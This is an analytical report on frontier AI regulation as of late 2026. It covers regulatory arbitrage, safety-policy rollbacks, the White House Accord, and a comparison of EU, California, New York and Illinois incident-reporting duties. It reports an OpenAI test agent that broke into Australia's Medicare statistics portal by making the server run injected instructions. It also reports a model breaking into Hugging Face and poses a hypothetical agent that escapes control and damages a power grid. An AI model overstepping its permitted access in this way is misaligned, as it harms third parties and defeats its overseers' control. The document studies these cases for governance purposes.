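Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

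OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after its staff knew. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security team first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

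On the published facts, none of the obvious reporting duties seems to have applied to OpenAI:

- Australia's data-breach scheme covers personal information and places the duty on the organisation that holds it, which here was not OpenAI.
- California's frontier law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and nothing published about the Medicare case points to that.
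- The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on serious harm, and it probably did not cover an internal model that nobody in the EU could buy.
- New York's law was not yet in force, and the voluntary US federal practices came out only afterwards.

An early briefing for the responsible Australian minister likewise stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The government has since begun considering whether to require reports of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

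Australia has a stronger territorial claim under criminal law, because the computer was there. But the basic offence of unauthorised access in its Criminal Code requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether existing law suits AI agents.

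A law that applies only when harm occurs can be enforced only if someone notices the harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have stayed undiscovered if the company had not sent its email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In cases like these, the only party with the records may be the developer, which is also the party an investigation would target.

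### How much arbitrage means moving

No company moved in the three cases above, although United Nations University's essay warns of developers moving to laxer countries. xAI chose which users to restrict, OpenAI chose when to disclose, and Anthropic obeyed an order that left it little choice. Three prominent cases are too few to show how often companies relocate, but relocation might not have helped in these cases. If X serves people in the UK, it must follow British law wherever its offices are. Australia's claim over the Medicare server would be the same if OpenAI had its headquarters in Singapore.

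Only the Fable 5 order depended on the developer being American. By cutting off foreign staff, it also gave a laboratory a reason to leave the United States. But the order covered sending the model abroad, so Anthropic would have needed the government's permission to take Fable 5 with it.

Other obstacles make it hard for a developer to relocate. Training requires large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, and US export rules restrict where the most advanced chips can go. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age, and that is a side task for a company that trains frontier models. Researchers can refuse to move. A developer that relocates but keeps its customers also remains subject to the laws on sales and users where those customers are.

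Smaller moves are much easier for companies to make. Inside the EU, a company can choose among national *regulatory sandboxes*, which are schemes for testing a product under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that different national approaches could encourage "sandbox arbitrage", partly because governments hope their sandboxes will attract AI businesses. The gain is limited because a sandbox cannot relax the AI Act's rules, and taking part does not create a presumption that a product complies.

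Frontier developers probably practise regulatory arbitrage mostly by choosing where to sell, which features to switch off and what to disclose. Companies are most likely to move work that they can separate from their headquarters, such as labelling.

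## Whether AI safeguards have been weakened because of competition

Competition can lower standards even if no company relocates, because governments and companies may relax their rules for fear of what others will do. Since 2024 both have weakened some AI safeguards and strengthened others. Showing that competition caused a weakening takes evidence that the people who decided on it were responding to a rival and would probably have decided differently without one. Lobbying, late paperwork, a lawsuit or an election may explain the change just as well.

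| Date | Decision | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier-safety bill | Stricter proposal blocked |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the previous US executive order on AI | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on rivals' conduct to its safety policy | Weaker under certain conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the security standard for its models | Weaker |
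| September 2025 | California adopts a frontier law | Stronger |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | No rule removed directly |
| February 2026 | Utah's frontier bill dies after a White House letter | Proposal blocked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Weaker |
| May 2026 | Colorado rewrites its AI Act | Weaker |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones duties for high-risk systems | Later |
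| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models | Stronger |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause training or releases | Stronger in practice, voluntary |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Stronger on paper, voluntary |

### What governments gave as reasons

The EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. Providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The package also added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or of children.

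In its November 2025 proposal to postpone some duties, the European Commission explained that the technical standards, the guidance and many of the national authorities were not ready. The standards were indeed late, since the EU published the reference of the first harmonised one only in October 2026, more than two months after the original deadline. The Commission also presented the package as a way to make European companies more competitive, so competition had some influence. But a race to build the most capable models should have weakened the duties on general-purpose models first, and the EU left those in place. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. One could reply that the EU has few frontier developers, so these duties mostly burden foreign companies, while the postponed ones burden many European firms. The EU would then be competing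 by reducing its own firms' costs, which has little to do with frontier safety.

On taking office in the United States in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report safety-test results to the government. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). But the change of government explains the decision at least as well as competition does, since the Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform.

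Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It opens by describing a race against foreign adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order did not itself remove any safeguard. Lobbying could also explain the order. Abiri documents that Google had asked the government in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier models, and that OpenAI had complained of a patchwork of state rules. Both companies appealed to national security, and the order alone does not show whether Trump believed them or only wanted to please them.

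Two months later the White House intervened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written HB 286, a bill with the same compute threshold as California's law. Its strictest duties, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents within 15 days, would have applied to developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The quoted words give no reason, so the motive has to be inferred from the executive order. Utah has no frontier laboratory to lose, so its senators probably did not fear an exodus. This looks more like federal pressure on a state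 than one state undercutting another. Fiefia went on to beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

Colorado did weaken its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' effects. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Legal risk is an obvious explanation, since xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the old Act, though no court had ruled when Colorado replaced it. Doubts about the Act also predated the lawsuits. Polis signed it in 2024 with a public warning about its effect on the state's technology industry, and legislators postponed it in 2025. Polis was worried about investment,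 but his warning concerned everyday uses of AI, where most of the harm stays in the state.

Britain delayed a promised AI law but did not weaken any law in force. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying to align with the Trump administration, and that some feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the report is right, this is the clearest case on the list of one government adjusting to another. However, the report relied on unnamed sources, and a long dispute over copyright and AI training also held up the bill.

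### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the versions from 2023 to 2025, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

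Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The old policy bound the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race it expected and had not yet lost anything by its pledge.

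What remains are commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in two situations:

- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
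- It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

These conditions don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic may still wait in that situation, but it has no duty to. Since April, the policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

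The main alternative explanation for the change is the difficulty of measuring risk. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it liked. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold has reason to drop a promise that depends on it. Anthropic had also loosened its policy earlier without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third-level security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. So the policy would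 probably have changed in 2026 even without competition. But competition best explains how it changed, since difficulty in measuring risk is no reason to make a pause depend on who is ahead.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even if every company followed this last condition, one developer with weak safeguards could still lead the others to lower theirs to slightly above its level.

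The two policies have opposite defaults when a company is unsure how its rivals are behaving. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has behaved badly before it can relax its ordinary requirements, so they still apply if it is unsure. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind, so without that evidence it doesn't have to delay. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, so the 2025 clause may not be a reliable guide to what the company will promise next.

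### Rules and practices that became stricter

California was the first state to adopt a frontier AI law, in September 2025, even though most of the leading American developers are there and it would have the most to lose from a strict law if states competed for laboratories by offering lax rules. New York's governor signed that state's law in December, days after Trump's order, and Illinois and Connecticut (with SB 5) followed in 2026, despite the threat of lawsuits and lost grants.

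Competition had some effect on how strict California's AI law is. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. In his veto message, he first cited the number of leading AI companies in the state, but his main objection was that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a less far-reaching law that relies mainly on disclosure.

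Voters also pushed standards up. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans.

The companies' pauses are harder to reconcile with a race. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI stopped any work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's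 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources into safety. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, one of the few public figures for the resources a safeguard requires at a frontier developer.

In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the pause in internal training and the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

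Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, offers a less flattering reading. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, which gave it less to lose by cutting back on training. The shortage came from demand for Astra after its September launch, so it fits the later pause better than the August one, which followed the break-in.

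On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company might extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei called six weeks significant given the competition between the big American companies, and that well over 100 people are moving to security, alignment and monitoring. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the accompanying halt to general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic made these decisions voluntarily, having abandoned its promise to pause nine months earlier. Rivals and governments can plan around a promise in a way they cannot plan around a voluntary pause.

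Amodei attributes such behaviour to a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then took an interest in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence on others' safety standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that racing on both safety and speed is not worthwhile if the safety standard at the top is still inadequate.

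Both companies now want limits that also bind their competitors. Amodei asked for a law. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds, and argued that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify the thresholds or what would happen to a company that crossed one.

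### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic had already promised embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with an employee's access, and Amodei notes that the accord also advocates similar steps.

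The accord slightly strengthens company practice, but it does not strengthen binding rules. Its signatories commit to more than federal law requires, and because it covers the main American rivals together, it reduces their fear that one of them will gain by being careless. However, a company can leave without penalty, no Chinese developer signed, and the administration that negotiated it was still trying to remove binding state laws. If Congress treated the accord as a substitute for a statute, its net effect could be negative. Competitive thinking also continued after the signing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that critics fault Anthropic for saying afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place".

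### Does regulation cost a country its lead?

Much American policy rests on the claim that safety rules slow domestic developers, that China will benefit from the delay, and that whoever leads will set the terms for everyone else. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing on the subject that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri quotes both men and also reports OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

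Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails by its own standards because it rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation substantially, whereas research on environmental regulation mostly finds small effects on competitiveness and some stimulus to cleaner technology. The third is that speed makes a country safer. Abiri replies that deregulation leaves everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. When each country follows the Regulation Sacrifice, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title, which is the outcome of the two-country game in which both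 are lax.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. Its final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped an earlier draft's blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He acknowledges that the evidence on Chinese motives is more circumstantial, because the government's deliberations are closed.

His first point could also support the opposite conclusion. If the gap is only two percent, even a modest delay might lose the lead, and anyone who expects AI systems to improve themselves soon will consider a lead of a few months decisive. His second point relies on industries where the product changes slowly. The figures for frontier AI are OpenAI's 20 percent overhead and Anthropic's six weeks, but both come from measures the companies chose themselves. They are little guide to the burden of disclosure laws like California's, which should be far lighter. The argument about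 losing the lead is therefore plausible against a long mandatory halt but weak against a duty to publish a safety plan, yet the Trump administration used it against such a duty.

The administration has also not always put keeping its AI lead over China first. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, according to Lau and colleagues. By May 2026, none of the approved chips had shipped. Advanced chips help a Chinese developer more than a reporting duty in Utah does, so the decision suggests that business interests partly explain a policy the administration defends on national security grounds.

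Amodei takes a position between the two. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow frontier AI development and keep export controls on chips. His plan would use the lead over those states to allow time for caution, so it works only while the lead exists and the government is willing to protect it.

### What competition explains

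Competition best explains the two company policies, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their rivals' conduct into the policies' conditions and no other explanation accounts for that wording. If the reporting is accurate, competition probably also explains part of Britain's delay.

The US government gave the AI race as the reason for its federal decisions, but an election and lobbying by companies pushed in the same direction, and the chip sales make that reason harder to accept in full. Utah's bill failed because of federal pressure. Colorado wanted to end a lawsuit, and its governor had long had misgivings about its AI law. The EU's delay was mainly due to unfinished standards.

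The race that officials describe also differs from the tax competition that researchers have studied, in which governments cut rates after others had cut theirs. The Trump administration pointed to China's speed and did not claim that China had relaxed its safety rules. A country can feel pressure from a rival's speed even if the rival's rules are strict, so common rules would relieve that pressure only if each side believed that they slowed the other.

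## How rules made in one large market spread, and where frontier laws already agree

Rules can also converge without negotiation. The best-known way is the Brussels effect, in which companies apply a large market's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, the law professor who named it in 2012, set out five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be expensive for companies to make a separate version for each market.

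Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. It separates a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. The EU's data-protection law had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China. Anderljung later helped draft the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, as a vice-chair.

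### The five conditions, applied to frontier models

With about 450 million people, the EU is too large a market for most developers to abandon permanently. But withholding one model for a few months costs them much less, as the delays by Apple and Meta suggest. Market size therefore gives the EU more influence over a company's whole business than over any single release.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Four months is too short to judge how it will use these powers. Developers can show that they comply with the Act without following the Code, so the Commission may have to judge several approaches.

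The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is strict in places. Developers who sign it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But the Code's requirement for a written safety framework matched what leading companies already did. California lawmakers found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with companies' voluntary commitments, the baseline for judging whether the EU changed their behaviour. A company that follows the Code worldwide may be continuing what it did before.

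European users don't move abroad when the law changes, so developers find it hard to avoid duties tied to sales. The EU AI Act constrains training and internal use much less until the developer sells the model in Europe.

How easily a company can split a product by market depends on the legal duty. A developer trains a model once for all markets, so safeguards built in during training and better security around the weights protect users everywhere. Filters on the finished model are easy to vary by country. X, for example, blocked Grok's undressing feature only where the law forbade it.

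Disclosure duties also differ in how easily they spread. Anyone in the world can read a safety framework that a company has to put on its website, but only the AI Office can read a confidential report sent to it. The Code relies mostly on reports to the regulator and asks for public summaries only where they help to manage a risk, while California requires publication. California's disclosure rules therefore spread more easily than the EU's, although California is a much smaller market.

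### What other lawmakers copied

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code might show which norms would shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. American lawmakers have since taken most of their text from California instead. Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

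New York's law closely follows California's. The governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and by April 2026 the legislature had replaced its text. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It lists the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order. It also opens with California's finding that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", with New York's name in place of California's.

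New York also weakened its RAISE Act when it amended the law to match California's more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the state adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

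Illinois copied parts of New York's and California's frontier AI laws and raised the standard. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as modelled on both states' laws. Illinois took the 72-hour reporting deadline and the $3 million penalty from New York and the whistleblower protections from California, and added a yearly outside audit, which neither state had. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the core requirements of all three laws substantially the same.

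The three frontier laws are nearly the same apart from their deadlines and where companies send reports, which weakens the common complaint that state rules are a patchwork. The complaint may well hold for AI law as a whole. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

One American bill did refer to EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate proposal numbered SB 3444, would let developers meet its safety requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's, but would not require them to do so. The bill's main purpose is to shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

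In Asia the evidence for copying is weaker. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same figure as California, 10^26 operations. But Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a short comparison by the law student Aryan Sharma, calls the South Korean and Chinese approaches "altogether distinct paradigms" from the European one. For frontier models, Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that the EU would set the pattern has not come true so far. However, they were forecasting the influence of the whole AI Act, including its rules on high-risk systems, so the frontier laws alone can't refute their forecast.

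### The duties side by side

The table compares the four frameworks that put specific duties on frontier developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code, which contains most of the detail. The EU and California rules are in force. The New York and Illinois rules start to apply on 1 January 2027, except for some Illinois duties, which begin a year later.

| Duty | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
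|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published from 2028 |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
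| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected by a general EU directive | Protected | Not covered by the Act | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has systemic-risk duties in the EU, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose such risks, but has none under the state laws. The EU also has no revenue test, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has the full set of duties there. In the United States it is exempt from the duties reserved for large developers, such as publishing a safety framework, but it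 still has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also bar it from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers, and require it to tell them their rights.

Most of these lighter duties are hard to enforce against a small developer. California's law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalties section covers only large ones. New York's clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), has the same limit. The start-up above would break the law by hiding an incident, but neither clause would let the attorney general seek a fine.

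The state laws require large developers to write a framework and comply with it, so a company can be fined for breaking its own promises. Under California's SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for that version. A promise to pause under certain conditions would therefore bind a company only until the company rewrote it. Anthropic dropped such a pledge in February.

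Illinois's law is the first in America to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, rather than testing whether the model is dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that developers must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

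The whistleblower clauses in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates. An engineer outside that group who notices the same problem must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's Act has no such clause and instead requires large developers to register with the state.

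The laws differ most in their penalties. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A California court could add up penalties for several violations, but a developer of that size would still fear the European fine far more if it believed that the Commission would impose one.

South Korea and China don't fit easily into these columns. South Korea requires companies to label AI-generated content, disclose their use of AI in services, and provide risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems. Sharma points out that many of these duties will stay vague until officials define them in secondary rules and guidelines. China's rules centre on controlling content in advance, labelling synthetic media and making platforms responsible for the content they carry. Officials have wide discretion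 over enforcement, so a company may face fewer lawsuits but a greater risk of being singled out by the authorities. Neither approach has much in common with a Californian framework for catastrophic risk, and the American frontier laws lack the labelling duties that matter most in South Korea and China.

### One incident, four reports

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027 a large American developer learns that an agent running on its model has escaped control and wrecked the control system of a power company in Germany. The failure injured a worker, but nobody is still in danger. The developer sells the model in the EU and in all three states, and has signed the Code.

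In the three states, this is a critical safety incident because a loss of control over a frontier model caused bodily injury, and the definition applies wherever the injury happened. In the EU it is a serious incident, and the shortest reporting deadline is for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Rules | First report due | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Wednesday 6 January | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, root cause and corrective action |
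| New York | Thursday 7 January, 09:00 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use was involved |
| Illinois | Thursday 7 January, 09:00 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | The same four items |
| California | Tuesday 19 January | Office of Emergency Services | The same four items |

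The European report is the most demanding. Few developers would know the root cause by Wednesday, so the Code lets them follow up later. It requires updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days, the longest limit, for serious harm to a person's health. These limits come from the Code, while the AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the Code would have more room to argue about when its report was due.

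If people were still in danger, all three states would require a warning to the appropriate police or public safety authority within 24 hours, by 09:00 on Tuesday. For a danger in Germany, that authority might be a German one, though the texts don't make this clear. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring notice to a foreign government.

The deadlines also depend on when the company is considered to have found the incident. Suppose its engineers have good reason to suspect a loss of control on Monday but confirm it only on Friday. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the report is due on Thursday, before the confirmation. Illinois uses the same test. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which the company could argue happened on Friday, moving the deadline to 23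 January. A developer with one worldwide procedure would probably design it to meet the two-day European limit and reuse its notes for the other three reports.

South Korea and China would probably treat an attack on one of their own power companies first under general cybersecurity law. That law mostly requires the company under attack to report it, although the AI developer might know the cause sooner.

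### An unofficial minimum and its gaps

Companies that train the largest models and sell them in both Europe and the United States already have a common set of duties, though no treaty created it. They must write down how they manage catastrophic risk, describe a new model's risks by the time of release, and tell a government about grave incidents within about two weeks. They can be fined if they don't. These duties apply to the leading American developers because of where they sell. A Chinese developer that stays out of both markets has little reason to follow them.

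The three state laws could make the overlap more formal. They let regulators designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards, and developers can then comply with that instead. In Illinois, the federal document must also require equivalent audits. But none of the three laws allows this for another state's rules or the EU's, so the developer in the example above still has to file four reports.

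Frontier laws only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. The three states require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The AI Act mostly leaves out models that a company keeps to itself, so the EU and the states don't share this duty. The states' incident reporting rules also probably wouldn't cover a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal.

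The laws also have no test in common. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One company could call a model dangerous if it helps a beginner make a pathogen, another only if it helps a trained biologist, and both would comply. Their published results would be hard to compare, and an Illinois auditor could approve both.

The last gap is in notifying other countries. If the damaged power company had been in Kenya, the three American states would still receive their reports, but no clause would clearly require anyone to inform the Kenyan government. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list. New York's law allows its office to share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but doesn't require it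 to.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and Anthony Albanese of Australia, signed a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Until governments agree on something firmer, other countries can count on seeing American reports only as yearly anonymised summaries, which California must publish from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

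## How AI labour moves to where workers are least protected

None of the frontier laws compared above gives developers duties towards the people who label their training data. Companies can also move this work more easily than almost anything else they do. A labeller needs only a computer, an internet connection and some command of the language, so an AI company can move the work to another country by changing suppliers.

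### One task and the contracts behind it

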